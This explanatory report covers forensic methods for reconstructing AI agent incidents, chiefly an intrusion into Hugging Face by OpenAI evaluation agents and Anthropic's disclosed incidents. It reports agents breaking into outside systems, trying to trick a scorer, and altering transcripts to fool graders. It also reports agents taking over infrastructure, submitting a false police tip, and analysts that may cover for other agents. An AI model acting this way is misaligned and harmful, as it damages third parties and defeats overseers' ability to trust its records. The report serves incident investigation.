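The same messages give a range for the clock error. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the index agent's clock runs ahead of the clean-up agent's. The question must have arrived after it was sent, so $\delta$ is less than 4 minutes 2 seconds (10:05:02 minus 10:01:00). The reply must have existed before the clean-up agent read it, so $\delta$ is more than 3 minutes 10 seconds (10:06:10 minus 10:03:00). The investigators then check the index agent's machine against a reference clock and find it four minutes fast. The question therefore arrived at 10:01:02, and the index agent wrote its reply at 10:02:10, more than two minutes before the deletion.

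The corrected order means the reply could have caused the deletion, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the clean-up agent might have emptied the folder whatever the reply said.

This method only works if investigators match each reading to the right message. If the index agent had sent the same answer twice, they could not have known which copy the other agent read. Wijk and colleagues used distinctive identifiers in the text to match important messages on the July board with the agents that wrote and read them. Each correct match fixes the order of two steps in two transcripts.

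Developers can build this kind of ordering into their logs in advance. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter $C$, raises it at every event and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If $a \to b$, then $C(a) < C(b)$, but a lower number alone does not show that an event came first.

### Estimating times that nobody recorded

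The transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing budget, so the researchers estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date or received a dated reply from a website. Often the agent saw the time only because it had internet access that OpenAI had not intended. The researchers then assumed that the agent worked at a steady pace between two such moments. If it saw time $t_1$ at step $n_1$ and time $t_2$ at step $n_2$, their estimate for a step $n$ in between was

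$$t = t_1 + \frac{n - n_1}{n_2 - n_1}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

An agent that saw a clock reading of 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260 would have reached step 220 at about 14:10. This estimate is wrong if one of the steps in between was a command that ran for twenty minutes. For steps before the first clock reading or after the last, the researchers extended the trend if at least four nearby readings fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

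To test the method, they hid known times one at a time, estimated each from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours.

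The researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when an agent had seen the clock, and the recovered times were correct to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. Even if one estimate in twenty were badly wrong, though, a random sample of ten would contain no bad ones about 60% of the time.

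Wijk and colleagues accept that some of their time estimates may be off by hours, especially near the start or end of a transcript. The estimates are good enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but too uncertain to show which of two agents had an idea first if they acted a few minutes apart. In that case, a message that one agent wrote and the other read is better evidence.

### Finding out which agent acted

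Investigators normally attribute an event to an account and a machine. With AI agents they also need the episode, because one machine or account may serve many. In the Hugging Face case, the account and the machine were of little help. Agents shared a login on the package server before the rebuild, so the login did not show which agent had acted. The commands that reached Hugging Face came from an outside machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. That customer was also a victim of the agents, so an investigator who relied only on the machine's address would have suspected the wrong party.

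Wijk and colleagues relied on the content of the messages instead. They took 100 random messages from the July board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

Those six messages show why an event on a server may have no matching action in a transcript. Some were sent during periods that a container reset later erased. The reset also returned the agent to an earlier state, and it later reasoned about its own messages without remembering that it had sent them. Another message came from a small program that an agent had left running, which posted it about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

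The agents' own names were less reliable. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. The researchers first thought PHASEONE was a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was a name only on their third visit to OpenAI.

On 13 July some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the writer held a particular secret key, whereas anyone can type a name. By the end of that day keys had been published under 19 names, but only about 430 of more than 70,000 messages had valid signatures.

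Attribution affects how many attackers a report describes. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, counted about 700 agents in the same attack.

### How two companies recognised one incident

Hugging Face and OpenAI found their first link between the incidents on 20 July, through stolen credentials that appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI says this overlap showed only that the incidents might be the same, and that two further matches strengthened the case. The hostname of OpenAI's package server (its name on the network) appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, as did an account with an outside storage service that the agents had used as a staging area.

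Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The agents had found the login for the storage account in a public place, so another intruder could have found it too. Anyone who got into the account could also have found the stolen credentials stored there, so the account and the credentials are not independent evidence. The hostname of a server inside OpenAI's research network is harder to explain as a coincidence.

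The transcripts later provided better evidence. They record agents carrying out the attack and then losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out. A second intruder using the same leaked credentials would not explain both facts.

However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so agreement between the two companies' accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone.

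### Turning events into a readable timeline

Hugging Face published its reconstruction as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) describes as extremely detailed. The company matched the agents' logs with its own and had to decrypt most of the agents' payloads. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the company's daily totals to get 17,613 recovered actions over four and a half days, an average of between two and three a minute.

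Hugging Face grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each. Grouping makes the record easier to follow because an agent that tries thirty versions of a command leaves thirty events for a single step. The company also had to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity, which requires more than a complete list of commands.

Totals can vary greatly depending on what investigators count. The agents on OpenAI's message board cut files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, each stored as a separate entry. Wijk and colleagues reduced about 1.2 million entries to just over 70,000 messages and files. Their count from the transcripts was higher, at about 110,000 messages, and they think most of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post. A command in a transcript therefore shows only that an agent attempted something,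 and investigators need the server's record to confirm that it worked.

Both inquiries gave much of the reading to AI systems because there was too much for a person to read. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, a token being a word or fragment of a word. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all.

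A finished timeline should also distinguish what was observed in the records from what was inferred. Wijk and colleagues observed in the transcripts that many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. They inferred that an outside process had killed the agents, because none of the agents had discussed a shared deadline. If later writers repeat this inference as fact, a reader might conclude that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the attack and stepped in.

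Even an event observed as the "first" is only the first in one set of records, which may be why OpenAI and Hugging Face date the agents' first commands on the outside machine several hours apart. OpenAI's own table gives some support to Hugging Face's earlier time of 04:01 on 9 July, because it shows that at 03:32 an agent posted on the message board full instructions for getting into a machine at Modal. If both companies mean the same machine, agents probably used the instructions within half an hour.

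Agents' written reasoning can also change how investigators interpret a sequence of actions. Hugging Face inferred from the actions it recovered that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. This was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and they found that most of the agents were looking for clues to how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

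## How far can the records be trusted, and what does silence in them mean?

The dates for the Hugging Face intrusion come mostly from the agents' transcripts and from messages they left on OpenAI's package server. Agents tampered with some of the transcripts, and they gained administrator rights on the server before OpenAI copied the messages. Other records never reached the independent investigators. An onset date can therefore be wrong because somebody changed an entry, or because records of an earlier instance are missing and the period appears free of misbehaviour.

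### How a log can reveal later changes

Investigators who hash a file when they collect it can show that nobody has altered it since. To cover the time before collection, the logging system has to compute hashes as it writes. The simplest way is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function, then

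$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ stands for joining two pieces of data end to end.

Suppose someone at the invented firm wants the office agent's trouble to look as if it began on 23 June, and removes the record of the 6 May deletion from the shared drive's log. The hashes after the gap no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the firm sends the newest hash to its insurer every night. The rewritten log's hash for 6 May will not match the one the insurer received that night, which reveals the forgery. This check would not detect a change made earlier that day, before the firm sent the hash.

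In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey describe a way to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. The machine shares a secret starting key with a second, trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so an intruder who arrives at noon cannot work out the morning's keys from the noon key. The intruder can write anything from then on, but any change to the morning's entries will fail the trusted machine's check.

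Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, because the checker has to recompute every hash between that entry and the one held outside. A Merkle tree is quicker. The system hashes every entry separately, giving $a_i = H(e_i)$, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. For four entries the root is

$$H\big(H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2) \,\|\, H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4)\big).$$

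Someone who holds the root can check entry 3 with only that entry, $a_4$ and the combined hash of the first two. In a log of a million entries, 20 such hashes are enough. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a log on this principle in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Auditors can also check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged, without trusting whoever keeps the log.

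With a log like this, an AI developer could publish one hash a day and later prove that a given transcript was the original while keeping the others private. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that their transcripts were unredacted. They noticed nothing that contradicted this, but they mention no earlier hash they could have checked the transcripts against.

A hash chain or Merkle tree cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a tool returns a false result, the log records that result and the hashes preserve it. The hashes also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

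### What the agents altered

The agents in the ExploitGym test had a motive to create false entries. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they believed, from reading the benchmark's paper, that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some earlier counts with looser criteria came to about 50%.

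Some agents could make a transcript show a result that the recorded command had not produced, and later a command other than the one that ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such alterations. All those that the researchers found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word and then paused instead returned a different word immediately.

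The figure of 96 is probably too low. It came from an automated search that missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the main message board. An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations entirely, and the researchers learned of them only on their third visit to OpenAI. The date of the first alteration is also uncertain. One apparent case seemed to predate the main board, but the researchers think a misplaced transcript section, a bad time estimate or a false alarm explains it.

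These alterations probably did little to distort the timeline. Before making each one, an agent had to take preparatory actions that remained visible in its transcript, and the agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning. Someone who read the whole transcript would usually have found the agent discussing what it was about to fake.

Agents also tried to erase entries that were already in their transcripts. They could edit some logs inside their own containers, but the real transcripts were recorded by a separate mechanism, as many of the agents realised. The researchers found no successful erasure up to 13 July. This is weak evidence that none happened, since a perfect erasure would leave nothing to find. Their stronger argument is that erasing a record without trace is far harder than the crude tests they saw, so they would expect to have found some attempts of middling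 skill as well. That argument is weaker for the following week, when agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure and the researchers had no transcripts to examine.

The messages raise a similar doubt, because agents could probably have deleted or edited them before OpenAI copied them from the server on 20 July. OpenAI's table of events shows agents with administrator rights on that server on 13 July and again on 19 July. The table also records that at 17:11 on 19 July somebody deleted computing workloads and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's cloud, and cleaned up afterwards, but it does not identify who. The agents may have been removing their own traces, or the responders, who began stopping the ExploitGym runs 26 minutes later, may already have been at work.

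Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the messages, because they saw agents try to delete or edit some but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to do so. The researchers also traced a sample of messages from the server to transcripts, which gives this view some support because it would have exposed forged messages if there were many. Finding deleted messages would require the reverse check, starting from the transcripts and looking for each message on the server. The transcripts do contain more messages than the server copy. The researchers think failed attempts to post account for most of the difference, which is possible, but deletions could also account for it.

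### How far the two accounts agree

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, but the two accounts otherwise agree on a good deal. Both describe agents that tried to tamper with their records, mainly to fool automated graders and seldom to deceive people, and neither reports an agent that succeeded in rewriting the record of past events.

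The disagreement may be about what counts as affecting a log. If a tool returns a false result and the log stores exactly what the tool returned, nobody has altered the log, but it is still misleading. OpenAI may have meant only that its logs were unaltered. Or its graders and monitors may read a different record from the transcripts it gave the outside researchers. The researchers guess, though, that a model checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they had.

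The first explanation seems more likely. OpenAI reviewed drafts of the outside report before publishing its own, so it presumably knew about the 96 transcripts when it made its statement. The three outside researchers could not respond because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, as one of them, Greenblatt, notes in a summary of their inquiry. OpenAI could settle the question by saying whether its monitors would have received the real result of an altered command or the false one.

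### Records that the investigators did not have

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's move to a fresh server on 6 July erased every message on the old board, but OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage the day before. Both can be true if the new server started empty, in which case the old messages may still exist. The outside researchers did not receive the old messages and saw no message-board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from those days.

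OpenAI's table shows that agents ran their own code on the old server during that gap, on 29 June, and gained lasting control of it. The outside report's silence about those days is therefore not evidence of good behaviour.

The choice of transcripts left a larger gap at first. During their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which were about the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of the 15 in their transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and traced 25% to the set. Allowing for some missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

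For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the main board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This larger set was the one in which they traced 93 of a fresh 100 messages to an exact action and six more to a likely author. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so they seem to have counted one message twice, which makes no practical difference.)

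They concluded that the agents in the enlarged set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts have gaps or end early. Both figures are uncertain because the sample had only 100 messages. With one message untraced, the first could be as low as about 95%, and with 93 exact matches, the second could be between about 86% and 97%. The researchers separately estimated that container resets had wiped 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with these figures.

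This test measures only how well the transcripts cover the board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by the board's address, and the sampled messages came from the same board, so an agent that broke the rules without using the board would appear in neither. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and only about 1,200 used the board. The outside inquiry therefore provides little evidence about what the others did.

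Agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of the package server, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages on the server during the period, a figure the researchers consider plausible but did not check carefully. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the server that agents had used for messages, though some of these may date from the week after the period under study. The researchers' search for other forms of communication missed one channel, which they found only by luck while searching for deleted messages.

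### When AI systems do the reading

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Over six days, the analysis used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and ran to well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to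 review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. Two analysts built on the same model are likely to share a blind spot, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

The researchers also could not rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have prompted it to cover for them. The researchers noticed no specific lie but are not confident they would have detected one. The evidence for ordinary unreliability is much stronger than the evidence for deception.

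A finding that something did not happen is harder to check than a finding that it did. If an analyst claims that an agent posted stolen credentials, a person can look up the message. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten candidates, and a check showed that between three and six were genuine. Nobody could check by hand all the text in which the search had found nothing. The claim that agents almost never thought of alerting a human therefore depends on the search's recall, the share of real instances that it finds. The researchers give no recall figure for any of their searches. OpenAI says that hindsight improved the recall of its own reviews, which covered millions of episodes, but it gives no figure either.

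### The arithmetic of silence

When recall is known, investigators can work out how much a search that found nothing rules out. Suppose a system ran a million episodes in April, and investigators pick 3,000 of them at random and find no misbehaviour. Assume for the moment that they would recognise every instance. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

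$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a sample of 3,000 episodes contains no instances of the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Up to about 1,000 of April's million episodes could therefore contain it.

An imperfect search weakens the result. If recall is $r$, the investigators notice an instance in only a share $pr$ of episodes, so the bound becomes

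$$p \approx \frac{3}{rn}.$$

With a recall of 60%, the upper bound rises to about 0.17%, or about 1,700 instances in the million. A clean sample can therefore show that a behaviour was rare in April, but not that it hadn't begun.

To date the first act, investigators have to search all of April. If the search had a 60% chance of catching each instance, it would miss all $k$ instances with probability $0.4^k$, which is 40% for one instance, 6.4% for three and 2.6% for four. Finding nothing would therefore make four or more instances unlikely, whereas the sample allowed for 1,700. But the search could still easily miss the one instance that marks the onset.

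Investigators can estimate recall by planting known instances among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds, but a small test gives only a rough answer. If the search finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, yet the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At 36%, the bound from the 3,000 episodes rises to about 0.28%. Planted instances may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the agent tried to hide what it did.

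Another way to estimate a search's recall is to run a second, different search and compare the results. If the first finds 20 instances and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found, then the first search's recall is roughly 10/15, or 67%. This suggests about 30 instances in total, of which the two searches together found 25. The recall estimate is too high if both searches tend to miss the same instances, as two AI analysts built on the same model probably would.

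The formulas also assume that episodes are independent. Agents that share a message board copy each other, so misbehaviour comes in clusters. If the 3,000 episodes came from 100 batches, and the agents within a batch nearly always behaved alike, the sample would give little more information than 100 independent episodes. The bound would then be close to 3%, thirty times what the simple rule gives.

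### Anthropic's widening search

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its own evaluations in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. On 9 September it disclosed another, which Muncaster describes in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) as the fourth case of unauthorised access to a third party's systems.

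*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find them. If each evaluation had produced 1,000 affected transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including even one, and Anthropic would have needed a sample of about 360,000 for a 95% chance. Once it had found the first case, checking everything else from the same partner would have been far more efficient.

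Even after a scan of that size, Anthropic published a report on 9 October about further incidents, some involving websites of federal, state and local government in the United States. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, writes that Anthropic's report described four types of behaviour, including submitting forms the model should not have submitted and bypassing restrictions on public data. According to a White House statement, Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September.

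One of the incidents was in police records before the review began. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to carry out example actions on random web pages. The model found an appeal for information about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. The Philadelphia police dated the tip to 18 July, three days before OpenAI's public admission, and had flagged it as spam. They learned where it came from only when Anthropic contacted them.

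Anthropic therefore took about two months from the start of its review to find this incident. The early searches may not have covered the transcript, or they may have covered it but targeted something else. The second explanation fits the September result, which concerned cybersecurity evaluations that had reached the open internet. The tip came from a task that sent the model to web pages, so internet access alone would not have marked it as suspicious. A search that finds nearly all break-ins can still miss nearly all false statements on web forms.

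Later news reports did not always describe new incidents. AFP's *Anthropic's AI Model Accessed US Voter Data* (2026) reported on 26 October that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get voter counts for Georgia during a statistics project. According to Engadget, the October report had already described a model that avoided a fee on a state agency's website for a statistics task, so this is probably the same event.

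Anthropic said that the cases "identified to date" in the October report had minimal real-world impact, which leaves open what further searches might find. It disclosed incidents in three rounds over ten weeks, but the order in which it found them is not evidence that Claude's behaviour was getting worse, since the false tip in the last round happened before the first disclosure. To tell whether the behaviour became more common, Anthropic would have to apply the same search, with a known recall, to transcripts from each month and compare the rates.

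## What can the hardware, the serving software and the settings show?

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. The chips may do arithmetic incorrectly, the serving software may give the model the wrong text or convert its output into words incorrectly, or someone may change the agent's instructions or permissions. Most of these causes leave records that the agent doesn't write, and some of those records can date the cause more precisely than a transcript can.

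### What survives on the machines

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In a data centre, a program called a scheduler decides which machine runs which job. The operator's settings determine how long the records last, so the lifetimes in this table are only typical.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it can date |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU memory | Until the program ends or the machine restarts | What was running when somebody copied the memory |
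| Disks | Until something overwrites the files or deletes the sandbox | When a program created or changed a file |
| Network flow records (which machines connected, when, and how much data passed, but not its contents) | Weeks or months | When data left, and roughly how much |
| Scheduler logs | Months or longer, since operators also use them for accounting | When a job ran, on which machines and from which account |
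| Power and utilisation readings | Days or weeks in full detail, then often only as averages | When a machine was busy |

Suppose the invented office agent ran on the firm's own server, and its transcripts are gone. The scheduler's log would still show that the agent was running on 23 June. If it sent the contracts to an outside address before deleting them, the flow records would show an outgoing transfer of about the right size. Power readings would confirm that the server was busy then, which helps if somebody may have tampered with the other logs.

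None of these records can show why the agent emptied the folder. A GPU does the same kind of multiplication whether the model is planning a break-in or summarising a contract. Memory comes closest, because it holds the text the model was processing, but investigators have to copy it while the program is still running.

Machine records matter most for periods without transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from after 13 July. Flow records and scheduler logs from the following week could show when agents ran and what they connected to, provided that OpenAI stored the records where the agents could not reach them.

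### Checking which weights ran

Investigators also need to know whether the weights that ran were the ones the developer had approved. Somebody might have swapped in a tampered copy, or an engineer might have loaded the wrong checkpoint. If the developer computed a hash of each weight file when it approved the model, investigators can hash the files on the server and compare the results.

A matching hash only describes the files on the day of the check. If somebody swapped them on 22 June and restored them on 24 June, a check on 25 June would find nothing wrong. It is better for the serving software to hash the weights every time it loads them and store the result in a tamper-evident log, such as a hash chain. Developers often compress weights or convert them to another number format before serving them. Either change produces a different hash, so the developer needs an approved hash for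 every version it serves.

A compromised server could report the approved hash whatever it had really loaded. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip or its firmware hashes each piece of software as it loads.
3. A checker on another machine sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes.
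4. The checker verifies the signature with the maker's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

The random number stops a server from replaying an old report. The report covers the weights only if the approved software hashes them as it loads them and adds the hash to the report. Operators also have to switch attestation on before an incident, because a report made afterwards describes the machine's state at that later time.

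Many causes remain possible even when the match is perfect. The approved weights may contain the tendency, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did. Someone may have changed the instructions, the serving software may be choosing words incorrectly, or a memory fault may have altered the weights after they loaded.

A model's name identifies even less than a hash does. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name*, from the newsletter highlearningrate (2026), recommends recording the scaffolding, prompts, context limits, reasoning effort, routing and tool rules with every production trace. Its example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which went back to an earlier review prompt after a change made it work worse.

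### Faults in the machine

A slightly defective chip can produce wrong results without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six training interruptions from this cause in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

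Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that always performs the same steps in the same order, so any difference had to come from the fault. The hardware errors came in bursts with long gaps between them. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in a hundred million. During pretraining, the models' average prediction error stayed close to normal, but their weights drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. During fine-tuning, some machines produced sudden jumps in prediction error, which in some cases ruined the model.

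Some of these machines worked properly at first and began to fail the tests only after being used in training, so passing a test before a training run doesn't show that a machine worked properly throughout the run. Passing one afterwards doesn't show this either, because some defects appear only at certain temperatures or loads.

A developer that keeps detailed training measurements has a better chance of dating such a fault. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that harmful faults can cause short spikes in the prediction error and in the size of the weight updates. In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, recomputing the latest training step as soon as their detector raised an alarm largely repaired the damage. However, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *TrainSDC* that deviations persist when a fault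 hits the calculations that determine which earlier words are relevant to the current one.

Faults can also occur while a trained model is answering. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three models across thirteen tasks and found that the models were most vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token. A fault in a calculation ends with that calculation, but a fault in a stored weight can affect every answer until the server reloads the weights.

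Radiation or ageing hardware can change stored weights by flipping a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this to image-recognition models in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, and another cut it to 0.02%. Random guessing among the thousand categories would score 0.1%. Two other flips each left the accuracy at 80.24%. Across five models, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to less than 0.1% with either of the damaging flips, and to 71.24% with either of the others.

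The difference comes from how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format these models used, some bits hold the exponent of a power of two, and others hold the digits which that power multiplies. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping one of the digit bits changes the weight only slightly.

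These accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts for each flip and model, with the GPU's error correction switched off. The same techniques produced no flips on two other types of GPU. The experiment still shows that the hash check can miss altered weights, because it changed the weights in the GPU's memory but not the file on disk. The file's hash would still match, and restarting the server would reload the good weights and destroy the evidence.

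Error correction can leave a trace of such faults. It repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA GPU adds each repair to a counter that any user can read. After a double flip, the GPUs in the study stop all running programs and permanently retire the affected row of memory at the next reset. An operator who saves the counter's value every hour can date a repaired flip to within an hour, and a retired row is lasting evidence of a fault. Three flips in the same block can go undetected. Deliberate attacks on four GPUs produced 387 double flips and only two triple flips, so such silent errors should be very rare without an attacker.

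### Could a fault produce a purposeful act?

An agent that breaks into a company must take many steps that fit together. A random change to a weight has no connection with any goal, and there are far more ways to damage such a sequence than to create one. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random flips in a small model's weights. Most trials left the model's ability to predict text near normal, but 26 (5.2%) damaged it severely. Measuring text prediction would not have detected a change in conduct, so the result supports only part of the argument.

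Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, compared more than 2,400 normal agent runs with more than 4,300 in which they had flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight. Many of the errors were obvious. Some agents repeated a single token until they reached the output limit, and others sent malformed tool calls, which they sometimes noticed and corrected. But a few agents wrote fluently and took valid but wrong actions, such as making an unjustified change to a transaction. A memory fault could therefore explain a single deletion of the wrong folder.

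The evidence on whether faults make models act harmfully is mixed. In scenarios where an agent could do harm, faults raised the rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% for one model, but lowered it from 5.6% for two others, to 3.4% and 4.5%. Rubey and colleagues say that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate such changes from ordinary variation between runs. The first model already acted harmfully in a third of its normal runs, so the faults at most made an existing tendency more frequent.

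In a follow-up experiment, Rubey and colleagues took one random fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, and ran the damaged model on the whole set of tests. Attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the workplace chat service Slack. The agent did its ordinary work as well as before. The researchers had chosen this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result is weak evidence of how often such faults occur. But it does show that random damage can make an agent much easier to misdirect while leaving it competent, so investigators shouldn't rule out a machine fault merely because the agent's actions were skilful.

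Investigators can rule out a hardware fault more confidently when the same behaviour appears on many machines. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and independent faults would not have made them all act the same way. A fault during training could have affected every copy of a model, but two models were involved, and it would have had to affect both.

The office agent emptied folders outside the archive on 6 May and on 23 June. If the scheduler's log shows that it ran on different machines on those dates, one faulty machine cannot explain both deletions. If investigators knew only about 23 June, and the server had restarted that night, they could not rule out a flipped bit. They could call it improbable, but it may have gone undetected and left no trace. A rerun that deleted nothing wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs even on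 healthy machines.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's serving software

Software faults are usually easier to date, because engineers record when they release each version. In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three causes the company eventually found and attributes the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone", so checking the weights would not have revealed any of them.

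| Fault | Began | Fix or withdrawal | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Fix released from 4 September, complete by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to words that did not belong | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
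| New code for choosing words triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The post-mortem gives both dates for the start of the third fault, in different passages. A time-zone difference or a release that took two days might explain this.

The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different types of machine. The first became much more common on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. While this fault was active, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. The routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because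 Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

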